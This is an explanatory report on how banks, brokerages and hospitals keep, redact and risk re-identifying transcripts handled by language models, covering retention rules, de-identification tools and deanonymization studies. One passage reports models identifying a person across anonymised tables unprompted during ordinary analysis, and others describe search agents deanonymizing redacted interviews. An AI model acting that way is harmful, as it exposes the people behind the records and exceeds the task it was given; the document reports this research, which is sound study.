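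The guidelines require a written security programme approved by the board, a risk assessment and measures to match the risks. Banks must consider controls that stop employees from giving customer information to someone who seeks it by fraud. Regulators wrote this rule long before language models, but it is highly relevant to banking chatbots. Daniel knows Helen's birthday, her old address and probably her mother's maiden name. An employee who hears a man's voice on Helen's account may become suspicious, but a text chatbot that checks only those facts could give him her current address.

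The act's privacy rules let customers refuse some kinds of sharing with unaffiliated companies. Under an exception, a bank can generally send transcripts to a company that processes them on its behalf without offering this choice, but the rules limit what that company may then do with them. The company would have trouble using the exception to justify training its own general-purpose model on Helen's call.

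Lenders outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and car dealers that arrange loans, follow the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule instead. This rule is more specific and requires encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions. Firms must also dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless a law requires them to keep it longer or they have a legitimate business need to do so.

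### Outside suppliers and DORA

A bank remains responsible for its customers' records when a supplier processes them. In guidance issued in June 2023, US banking regulators advised banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the end of the relationship. A bank investigating a model provider should also check the provider's own suppliers, because a customer's transcript may be stored by a cloud company that the bank's contract doesn't mention.

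The European Union put similar expectations into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. A European bank must keep a register of its contracts for digital services. Each contract must state where the supplier processes and stores data, and how the bank gets its data back if the supplier fails or the contract ends. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a tested plan for leaving it. A tool that summarises complaints might not fall into that category, but a model that answers most of a bank's calls probably would.

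DORA also lets EU authorities oversee suppliers directly when much of the financial sector depends on them. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, includes 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Banks can rent language models through any of these three. No company on the list has developing language models as its main business, so a bank that contracts directly with such a company does not benefit from this oversight.

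### Model-risk guidance without generative AI

From 2011, US banks checked their models under SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that called for independent validation and continued monitoring. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new letter to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

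The regulators' new guidance on model risk gives little help to a bank that summarises calls with a language model. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The bank still has to meet the safeguards guidelines and manage its suppliers, but it must decide for itself how to validate a summary. The regulators plan to request information on generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which also describes countries' approaches as increasingly divergent.

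The UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank took the opposite course from the US regulators by proposing AI risk guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover generative AI and agents. The European Banking Authority reported the same month that it had found no significant contradictions between the EU's AI Act and banking law. None of these specifies how long to keep prompts.

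### Communications that firms must keep

US securities rules require broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, to preserve the communications they send and receive relating to their "business as such". SIFMA's *Communications Retention Rules*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, gives the retention period as three years for broker-dealers and five for investment advisers. In the EU, investment firms must also record phone calls about client orders and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the supervisor asks.

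Helen's dispute isn't securities business, so these periods don't apply to it. But the US rules on disputed card payments require the bank to keep, for two years, evidence that it handled the dispute correctly. A case note with the date of the call, the amount and the bank's decision would supply much of that evidence without including Ruth's street.

A brokerage is responsible for what its chatbot tells investors and has to keep a record of those conversations. Diamond and Sheridan explain in *AI Prompts and Responses* that FINRA settled this in its published answers on advertising rules. They also discuss text exchanged only between an employee and a model. In their example, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedures and keeps none of the exchange. When FINRA finds a flaw in the procedures, the firm can't show how it arose.

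Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against requiring firms to keep prompts as communications. A prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which firms don't normally keep as communications, and drafting a compliance procedure may fall outside "business as such". But the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and the exchange can show how the firm reached a decision, which is the kind of evidence the rules are meant to preserve.

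The search-query comparison is the stronger argument against keeping prompts. The argument about "business as such" became weaker in February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a brokerage's claim that it didn't have to keep certain text messages, including some on compliance matters. Diamond and Sheridan also cite a ruling that a defendant's AI-generated documents weren't legally privileged, and infer that people can view such exchanges. That inference is weak because sharing text with an outside company can undermine confidentiality even if none of its employees reads it.

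US regulators haven't settled whether AI output counts as a record. FINRA has put the question to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *FINRA Updates* by Smarsh, which sells archiving software. Duane Morris found no answer as of July 2026. The SEC put two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, and one is meant to clarify or remove the "business as such" test, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

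The status of an AI-written summary depends partly on what the firm does with it. If a broker emails the summary to a client, it's a communication like any other. If the broker files it for colleagues to rely on, it looks much like an inter-office memorandum, which the SEC rule expressly covers. If an employee reads a draft once and closes it, its status is as uncertain as that of a prompt.

A summary can't replace a client's message, because the rule requires keeping the originals of communications received. Also, if a client writes "sell fifteen, not fifty" and the summary records fifty, only the original shows who made the mistake.

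Diamond and Sheridan advise cautious firms to allow only approved AI services that preserve prompts and answers. FINRA suggests storing both as one way to monitor a system. The AI provider's log is a poor archive because a provider that promises zero data retention will have no records to hand over. SEC rules also require outside companies that store a firm's records to promise to hand them over on request, and SIFMA reports that many cloud companies refuse to make that promise.

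### When one rule requires keeping and another deleting

The GDPR bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and people can ask for its erasure. A firm can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. A European investor therefore can't make a firm erase a recorded share order after two years. Once the required period ends, the firm needs another valid reason to keep the recording, such as a lawsuit.

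For card data, PCI SSC similarly says that PCI DSS doesn't override local laws on keeping audio. Keypad entry avoids the conflict because the firm can keep the complete recording without storing any card digits.

The conflict is harder when a firm doesn't know whether it has a duty to keep something. A brokerage that saves every prompt for three years, in case prompts count as records, builds a second store of its customers' conversations. If it deletes them, it may be destroying records it had to keep. The trade association SIFMA told the SEC in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that current rules cause "massive over-retention". Its evidence comes from small, informal surveys of firms that would benefit from looser rules, but the incentive it describes is real. SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices*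 proposes limiting the duty to client-facing communications about investment advice or transactions. That limit would presumably exclude most internal prompts.

AI also gives firms a commercial reason to keep records longer. InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) reports that investment advisers who used to delete client records after five years may now keep them for use in AI systems. The SEC's rule allows this because five years is only a minimum. Under the GDPR, the hope that old conversations might one day be useful to a model would be a weak reason to keep them.

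Helen's bank can reduce the conflict by setting a separate retention period for each part of the call. It never stores the card digits, keeps the case note for two years, and deletes the recording and transcript once the dispute and any complaint are over. The prompt log can hold the instruction, the model version and a reference to the transcript instead of another copy of it. The bank would then have fewer copies to delete, although it would still need to remove the passages and embeddings from the search index. After the deletion, however, nobody can check what the model read, so a firm that must be able to reconstruct its decisions has to keep the transcript as long as the log.

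## Removing identifiers before the model reads the text

A bank that removes card digits from a transcript before a language model reads it can remove other identifiers at the same point, and a clinic can do the same with the details on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list. Software has to find these identifiers first, because a caller's surname, phone number or sister's street could appear anywhere in the call.

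### Rules, recognisers and language models

The oldest tools use pattern rules and dictionaries. A rule describes the form of an identifier, such as the ten digits of a US phone number, and a dictionary lists names and towns. Rules are fast and rarely remove the wrong thing, but they miss identifiers that have no fixed form. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules on notes from a children's hospital. The rules found 57.4% of the identifiers, and 96.4% of their removals were correct. In Helen's call, a dictionary would catch Daniel and Ruth but not "oak a four", because it is three ordinary words.

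A trained entity recogniser is a small language model that has learned from texts in which people marked the identifiers. It uses the surrounding words to classify each word, so it can recognise a surname that no dictionary contains. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines a recogniser with rules. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 maths tutoring chats that a tutoring platform had already run through Presidio. Presidio had missed 159 names, apparently because of small typing differences. For example, it catches "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". It had also mistaken part of the answer to a division for a driving licence number. Nearly 65% of the messages it changed contained a wrong removal. These counts are estimates because the researchers never saw the original text and inferred it from context with a language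 model's help.

A large language model needs only instructions to remove identifiers. In a call transcript, it may recognize "oak a four" as a surname because the employee has just asked for the caller's name. But it also makes mistakes. *PRvL* (2025) gives examples of models that removed a restaurant's name, left "Jordan" in a sentence while removing the date next to it, or added masks where there was nothing to hide.

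Some redaction tools have the model rewrite the whole text with the identifiers replaced, which can change other words too. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) presents a toolkit that avoids this by having the model only list the identifiers. Ordinary software then finds each one in the original text and replaces it. If the model invents or rewords an item, the software finds no match and ignores it.

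The toolkit can also run rules and a recogniser alongside the language model, and removes everything any of them finds. On hospital nursing notes, the language model alone found 95.6% of the identifiers and a recogniser trained on clinical text found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, largely because the recogniser caught 19 of the 23 places the language model missed. If one layer fails, the toolkit returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a finished one.

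Asking a language model to check the results is less useful. When Burkin had the model review its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tested 14 setups that made several model calls per note, and none did better overall than a single call with good instructions.

### Masks and realistic substitutes

The software can mask each identifier it finds or replace it with a realistic substitute. Suppose it finds every name and address in Helen's call except her sister's name. With masks, one sentence reads "I'm at my sister Ruth's on [STREET]", and a reader knows that Ruth is a real name because all the others are masked. With substitutes, Daniel becomes Peter and the sentence reads "I'm at my sister Ruth's on Mill Lane", so the reader can't tell that Ruth is a real name.

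Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. It works best when the tool misses few names. If the tool replaces 98% of names, a reader who assumes a given name is real will be wrong 49 times out of 50. If it replaces only half, the reader will be right half the time. The method also fails against someone who knows the family, since Daniel would recognise Ruth's real name among the fake ones.

Choosing good substitutes for identifiers takes some care. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,381 real notes from Stanford's hospital for other researchers to use. They replaced names with plausible ones and gave record numbers new digits in the same format. They also moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so that a reader can still see how long a treatment lasted.

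A bank that only wants a summary can replace names with numbered masks. The model reads that [PERSON 1] has left [PERSON 2] and is staying with [PERSON 3], and the bank's software puts the names back into the summary. If a transcription error makes a caller appear as Helen in one line and Ellen in another, she may get two different numbers.

When the tool removes something it shouldn't, a substitute makes the error harder to notice than a mask does. A recogniser might take the Huntington in "he has Huntington's" for a surname. A mask leaves "he has [NAME]'s", which a doctor can see is wrong, while a substitute might leave "he has Patterson's", which looks like a disease the doctor hasn't heard of. Masks are therefore safer in text that someone will use to treat a patient.

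### How many identifiers remain

Recall is the share of the identifiers in a text that a tool finds. Precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers. A tool with low recall leaves personal details in the text, and one with low precision damages the text by removing other words.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 transcripts with 12 identifiers each, and its tool has 98% recall. Of the 120,000 identifiers, 2,400 remain. If misses are independent, a transcript comes out clean with probability 0.98^12, or about 78.5%, so about 21.5% of the transcripts still contain at least one identifier. The same calculation for other levels of recall gives:

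| Recall | Identifiers left | Transcripts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12,000 | 71.8% |
| 95% | 6,000 | 46.0% |
| 98% | 2,400 | 21.5% |
| 99% | 1,200 | 11.4% |
| 99.9% | 120 | 1.2% |

In practice, misses tend to cluster in the same transcripts. A tool that misses "oak a four" once will probably miss it every time, and a noisy line garbles several details of the same call. As a result, fewer transcripts contain missed identifiers, but each of those contains more of them. In the extreme case, all 2,400 missed identifiers would be in 200 transcripts from which the tool had removed nothing.

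Higher recall usually means lower precision. At 98% recall, a tool with 83% precision would also remove about 24,000 harmless passages from these transcripts, and one with 54% precision would remove about 100,000.

Many studies combine recall and precision into a single score called F1, their harmonic mean. F1 weights the two equally, although leaving Ruth's street in the transcript is much worse than removing a harmless word. Overall recall can also be misleading. Dates made up 72.1% of the identifiers in the notes that Palacios and colleagues used, so a tool could have high overall recall on those notes while missing many phone numbers.

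### What the 2026 tests found

Burkin published the toolkit's results in November 2026. The test used 1,307 nursing notes with 889 identifiers and 494 discharge summaries with 29,023, all from one hospital and with made-up identifiers in place of the real ones. Each cell gives recall, then precision:

| Tool | Method | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, highest recall | Language model, recogniser and rules | 98.9%, 54.3% | 95.3%, 95.9% |
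| Burkin's toolkit, highest precision | Language model and rules | 96.5%, 83.2% | 94.0%, 99.3% |
| Stanford/Penn | Recogniser | 96.1%, 63.6% | 73.8%, 98.3% |
| deid | Rules and dictionaries | 97.3%, 72.6% | 92.1%, 95.8% |
| Philter | Rules and dictionaries | 91.5%, 6.7% | 99.4%, 72.5% |

The language model's main advantage on the nursing notes was precision, since the older tool deid, which includes lists made for those notes, found about as many identifiers. The large gap on the discharge summaries comes almost entirely from names that Burkin's software had put into blanks with no clear label. The Stanford/Penn recogniser found 40.7% of these names and the full toolkit found 89.2%, while both found more than 99% of the other identifiers. The comparison also favours the toolkit because an AI assistant wrote the toolkit's instructions using Burkin's descriptions of misses in other notes from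 the same collection, while the other tools ran with their usual settings.

Recognisers can fail badly on text unlike their training data. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a recogniser trained on a different collection found 39% of the names in these nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. The notes may suit dictionary tools unusually well, since developers have used the notes to build them, but a gap that size is a good reason to keep a dictionary as one layer when no language model is available. Adding a dictionary of census names to a language model barely improved recall and greatly reduced precision.

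Recognisers can also miss identifiers when names and addresses are unfamiliar. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (February 2026), Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues trained recognisers on discharge summaries with typical US identifiers, then tested them on summaries with names, addresses and phone numbers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali speakers. The recall of BERT, a small, widely used model, fell from 99% to between 75% and 83%. Llama-70B, a far larger model given only instructions, still found 95–97% of identifiers but removed too much ordinary text. Training BERT on a mixture of languages brought its recall back to at least 98%, even for a language left out of the mixture. None of the tests included Nigerian names such as Okafor.

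Places are difficult for every kind of tool to find. Posada and colleagues tested four large language models on the Stanford notes, and none found more than 66% of the locations. A small recogniser they trained themselves found 55%. It found 79% of the hospital names in these notes but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. Helen's safety depends on one street name, so these figures matter more for her than any average.

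### Identifiers that the human reviewers missed

Recall figures are accurate only if people have marked every identifier in the test notes. In August 2026, Palacios and colleagues showed that annotators can miss some. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The most accurate language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of these, while two purpose-built tools found 75.9% and 80.1%.

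The language models had also removed 414 items that the annotators hadn't marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged every one to be an identifier. They included abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings, which can help identify a child with a rare cancer. The researchers then added the missing labels to the ten notes with the most disagreement. Sonnet's recall on those notes was 97.2% against the old labels and 84.7% against the new ones, though the drop would be smaller on typical notes.

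When the researchers told the model to look for the hospital's abbreviations, buildings and pager numbers, it caught 48 of 61 identifiers it had missed before. They wrote these instructions after studying the same notes, so the gain may be smaller on new notes. A bank could similarly list its branch names and case number formats in its instructions.

Results also depend on what a test counts as personal information. Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.918 in this study but 0.636 on *REDACT* (2026), an artificial test with 51 kinds of personal information in 25 languages. It was still the best model on that test.

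An organisation needs to measure its removal tool's recall, the share of identifiers the tool catches, on its own transcripts. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen identifiers and the tool caught all of them, they can be about 95% confident that its recall is at least 99%. A language model should then search the same transcripts for identifiers the reviewers overlooked.

### Clinical facts lost along the way

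A tool that removes identifiers can also remove a test result or part of a patient's history by mistake. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 wrong removals by each of several tools. In referral letters to rheumatologists, 89 of the 500 wrong removals by Llama 3.3, a large language model, affected clinically relevant information, and physicians rated 67 of those as serious. The figure for a recogniser combined with Presidio was 14 of 500.

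In the referral letters, however, Llama wrongly removed far fewer words or parts of words in total, 2,404 against 29,609 for the combined tool. If the samples are representative, about 430 of Llama's wrong removals and 830 of the combined tool's affected clinical information. In a set of discharge summaries, Llama made more wrong removals than the recogniser, about 25,000 against 9,000, though the recogniser had learned from text in the same collection. Language models are thus not always the worse choice, but in the referral letters each of Llama's wrong removals was more likely to affect clinical information.

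Some losses are deliberate. The categories in *DialogPII*, the collection of artificial dialogues, include medication names, so a tool trained on it would try to remove "hydralazine" from the transcript of Mr Reyes's visit. That may suit a study of how patients talk to doctors, but it would ruin a study of side effects. The doctor treating Mr Reyes should work from the original transcript.

### Numbers, names and emails in speech

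Few published results come from real customer calls, which are hard to share because they contain personal information. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes only a handful of studies on call centres and other speech. Most of the detailed measurements below come from artificial speech or other kinds of recordings.

*MARIMBA* (Amadori, 2026) tested a detector on 200 short generated clips of Brazilian Portuguese speech, half of them with one identifier each. The detector made no mistakes on correct transcripts. On machine transcripts it found every email and street address and 95% of the names, but only 70% of the phone numbers and 60% of the taxpayer numbers. Each percentage is based on only a few clips. Changing the speech recognition software raised the same detector's F1 from 0.904 to 0.975, so a bank may gain more from better transcription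 than from a better detector.

Live redaction is harder, because the software must decide before the speaker has finished. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) describes a system that transcribes at most 1.3 seconds of speech at a time. Its best detector had an F1 of about 55 out of 100 on these transcripts, compared with 87 on correct ones. This score counts a garbled name as a failure even if the system removes it, and a more lenient measure gave 69. About a quarter of the transcribed words were wrong, so a bank that can wait until the call ends should get a more accurate transcript and better redaction.

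*DialogPII* reports a smaller loss on artificial dialogues, where F1 fell from 89.3 on the written versions to 85.5 on machine transcripts. On ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, a model trained on the machine transcripts scored 72.6. The calls differed from the training dialogues in subject and style, so speech alone may not explain the gap.

Even in a correct transcript, an identifier may appear in a form that the rules don't match. In one *DialogPII* transcript, the digits of a passport number appear as words, and the French postcode 75002 becomes "75,002", which looks like a quantity. Helen might give her email as "h dot okafor at example dot com", which has no @ sign. Software can convert these forms to the usual written ones before it applies the rules, as long as it keeps track of where each piece was in the original transcript.

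Callers also split numbers across several turns. Helen says 937, the employee repeats it, then she says 555, and so on. A tool that processes one turn at a time finds only short groups of digits. Burkin's toolkit, designed for written notes, ignores numbers of three digits or fewer, so it would miss groups like these. If the language model joined the groups into one phone number, the software would discard the number because it doesn't appear in that form in the text. A bank should therefore join neighbouring turns before searching for numbers.

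The bank can also search for details it already has. Its records contain the name Okafor, and a search by sound could match it to "oak a four". This wouldn't help with Ruth or Alder Street, which aren't in the bank's records.

If the bank keeps the audio, it has to remove the identifiers there as well. *Audio De-identification* (2019) set out the basic method, in which software transcribes the recording, finds the identifiers and cuts the matching stretches of sound. But the method can't find words that speech recognition skipped. *RedactOR* (2025) adds a 300-millisecond safety margin and uses a language model to assess whether stretches of speech missing from the transcript are likely to contain an identifier.

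### Local and hosted redactors

A redactor that runs on a provider's servers has to receive the raw transcript. If a bank uses a provider's model to remove a customer's street name and then sends the result to the same provider for a summary, the provider has already received the street name. Hosted redaction hides identifiers only from later recipients, such as researchers, analysts or a second provider.

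Using a hosted model to remove identifiers can make sense for a hospital that wants to share notes for research and has a suitable contract. Palacios and colleagues used hosted models under a business associate agreement, and the service did not keep the text or train on it.

Local redaction no longer requires a data centre. Burkin's toolkit ran on a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card, and its language model took 0.4 seconds per nursing note and 7.5 seconds per discharge summary. Small recognisers such as BERT are much faster than large language models. On data-centre hardware, Zambare and colleagues measured 2,048 words per second for BERT and 10 for Llama-70B. At those speeds, processing 10,000 transcripts of 1,500 words each would take about two hours with BERT and about 17 days with Llama-70B.

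Large hosted models can also help build a local tool. Posada and colleagues estimated that running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on all of Stanford's clinical text would cost about $694,000. Instead, they had it label about 13,000 notes and used the labels to train a small recogniser that runs on an ordinary workstation. Recall, averaged across types of identifier, was 90% for Gemini and 81% for the recogniser.

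That loss is substantial, but a local redactor with 81% recall still keeps about four out of five identifiers from the provider, whereas a hosted redactor exposes all of them to the company that runs it. Helen's bank should therefore redact locally, and use a language model as one of the layers if it can afford the hardware. Even a perfect redactor would leave in the mentions of gambling, the lost job and the separation, and someone who knows the couple might recognise Helen from those details.

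## Identifying people from text with the names removed

Re-identification means working out whom a de-identified record is about. Nobody needs a name for this if the remaining details fit only one person, and each of those details can be quite ordinary. Suppose a transcript from a city of 400,000 adults reveals the speaker's sex, birth year, occupation and one long-term illness:

| Detail in the transcript | Share of adults it fits | Adults who fit everything so far |
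|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | All | 400,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |
| Birth year | 1 in 60 | 3,333 |
| Occupation | 1 in 200 | 17 |
| Illness | 1 in 20 | 0.8 |

The multiplication assumes that the details are independent. For example, it assumes that the occupation is equally common among men and women, which is often false. If nine in ten nurses are women, the city has about 30 female nurses born in a given year but only about three male ones.

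The speaker certainly fits, so 0.8 is best read as the average number of other people who do. About 43% of the time, there will be no others. Someone who picked a name at random from a list of everybody who fits would be right about two times in three.

Data publishers commonly set a minimum group size. A US Medicare agency, for example, withholds any figure that covers fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), which presents a medical AI system designed to protect privacy, uses the same threshold. It checks the details in the system's messages to specialist agents against the records of 205,504 emergency patients, and counts a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients match. UK guidance on health data uses a minimum of five, which Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) adopt in *RAT-Bench*, a test of anonymisation tools. Under either standard, the speaker above does not count as re-identifiable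 until the illness is mentioned.

People could be identified from records without names long before language models existed. Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Palacios and colleagues cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that gave the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. News reports about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them to their records.

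### What a model can infer

A caller who mentions that she had just started sixth form when the Twin Towers fell reveals that she grew up in Britain and was born in about 1985, without giving a name or date for a redactor to remove. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from such remarks in online comments. According to Lermen and colleagues, the models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but made the work much cheaper. AutoProfiler, a later system of four cooperating agents, extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy, though its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to connect profiles to real people.

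Hospital notes contain similar clues. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Safe Harbor can't break the link between a note and its patient, because illnesses and habits also depend on who the patient is. The researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital and removed identifiers with Philter, one of the tools in Burkin's comparison. They trained BERT, a small model, to predict the patient's sex, borough, neighbourhood income and type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on everything else.

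Jiang and colleagues tried to identify individuals by matching these guesses against a list of all the patients and picking at random from those who fitted. At best, they found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as when they guessed the most common value for each attribute. A real attacker would rarely have the full patient list, or notes from the same hospital to train on. But the test ignored the most revealing details, such as an unusual job or a brother's illness. The six attributes allow only 5,760 combinations, so on average about 30 of the study's patients share each combination.

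Two of the paper's conclusions are overstated. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to all 278 million urban Americans and conclude that over 800,000 people would be exposed. But in a list that long, far more people would fit each set of guesses, so a random pick among them would almost always be wrong. The paper also reports that BERT predicted a patient's borough nearly as well from de-identified notes as from full ones, scoring 78 compared with 83 on a scale where 50 is chance. It concludes that most of the risk comes from content that Safe Harbor allows. That may be true of boroughs, but a name in a full note identifies the patient outright.

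### From clues to a name

A model with web search can look for the person behind a text as well as describe them. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing names and some other details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used a model to pick out the interviews in which scientists discussed published work, and then an agent to search for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the matches were dissertations, which have one author. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee could be.

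Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed" to them.

Other researchers repeated the experiment or tried different records. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) tried to identify the participants in every interview in the collection. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026) gave a search agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify some of the scientists and also users of Hacker News, a technology forum, at a cost of $1–4 per profile.

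| Study | Records attempted | People or works identified | How the researchers confirmed a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 of 125 interviews with scientists | 6 | Compared the publication with the transcript by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of the same 125 | 9, plus 2 judged wrong | By hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 | The agent named the same person in at least three of four runs |
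| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 | The user belonged to their own group of at most 12 people |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226, plus 25 wrong | The users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles |

Wen and Li's figure of 3.4% is the best guide to a mixed group of people, because they didn't select promising cases first. The figure is still uncertain, because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names and an agent can name the same wrong person four times. On the first pass, the agent gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of those cases it had only found the published interviews themselves.

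The Hacker News result is more certain but less typical. These users had publicly disclosed their identities, and the researchers removed the names and links before the test. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts.

They also tested a method that needs no web search. A model summarised about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and 987 LinkedIn profiles, and software used embeddings to find the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model then chose the most likely account or chose none, and another rated how convincing the match was. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older statistical method did so for 0.1%. A thief who had a bank's redacted transcripts and its customer list could try the same steps, although none of these studies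 tested that.

People with a large public record are the easiest to identify. Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best agents identified 47–48% of the people. On average, agents confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because universities and journals publish exactly what a professor works on, while many actors share the same film credits.

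Mr Reyes has presumably published nothing about driving a school bus, so a stranger with a search engine might not be able to identify him. None of these experiments measured what an acquaintance could recognise, so their success rates are a poor guide to what his colleagues at the depot, or the person Helen has most reason to fear, could work out.

A model may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one anonymised, with exactly one person in both. They asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. An analyst who asks a model to compare redacted complaints with the bank's customer list could therefore find Helen's name in the answer.

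An instruction to protect privacy reduced the rate at which Claude identified people to 7%, while its success at the analysis fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked for a particular customer's anonymous record, the same instruction stopped nearly all matches, but success at the legitimate part of the task fell from 99% to 45%. Such instructions can keep honest analysts from identifying people by accident, but they don't stop an attacker, who can leave them out.

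### Answers that point to a patient

A hospital may keep its notes private and still reveal a patient's identity through a model's answers. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model advises on discharging a patient. The answer contains no name, but it mentions that the patient lives in a car without a refrigerator for injections, has suicidal thoughts and refuses to tell the family, so anyone who works on the ward would know who the patient is.

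The test has 2,938 questions based on published case reports. A model added sensitive facts to each report, such as homelessness or a mental illness, and another wrote a question that was easier to answer well with those facts. The researchers then counted how often an answer revealed at least one of them, and scored its usefulness out of five:

| Version of Med42-v2-8B, a medical model | Answers that revealed a sensitive fact | Usefulness |
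|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72.8% | 3.87 |
| Further trained on the test's own examples | 38.9% | 4.25 |
| Random changes to its choice of words | 20.5% | 3.03 |

These percentages measure how often facts were disclosed, and nobody tried to match the answers to people. They probably overstate even the disclosures, because another model flagged them, and its reported accuracy implies that human reviewers would reject roughly a third of the answers it flagged.

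Some of the disclosures are also useful. The discreet version of the discharge advice recommends "proper medication storage", but a nurse who doesn't know about the car may send the patient away with a drug that has to stay cold. The nurse handling the discharge should see the full answer, while a manager asking why discharges run late only needs to know that storage was a problem.

### Rewriting the details

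An organisation can make details less specific as well as remove names. In the city of 400,000, a ten-year age band fits about 1 adult in 6, and a broad job category might fit 1 in 10. If the text gives these instead of the birth year and occupation, about 3,300 people fit the description instead of 17. Once the illness is mentioned, about 170 people fit instead of one.

How useful a vaguer transcript is depends on what the reader needs. If Mr Reyes's transcript says "I drive for work" instead of mentioning the school bus, his doctor still learns that he is driving despite his dizziness. "I have a job" would hide that, and neither version would help a researcher who studies the health of school bus drivers.

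Language models can do this rewriting, and Wen and Li compared several methods on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one agent had already identified, so the success rates are higher than before:

| Change to the interview | Average success of 12 attackers | Success of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
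| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Cut phrases that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking helped little because these interviews contained few names. Attackers identified people from the combination of a role, a project and a period of time. False details gave the lowest average, but some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the record untrue, so it can't be used to treat a patient or settle a complaint.

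In another approach, by Staab and colleagues, one model tries to infer personal details from the text, another rewrites the phrases that gave them away, and the process repeats. Krčo and colleagues tested this method on artificial medical, chatbot and meeting transcripts about people with realistic combinations of census details. They counted a person as re-identified if an attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the possibilities to fewer than five people in the United States.

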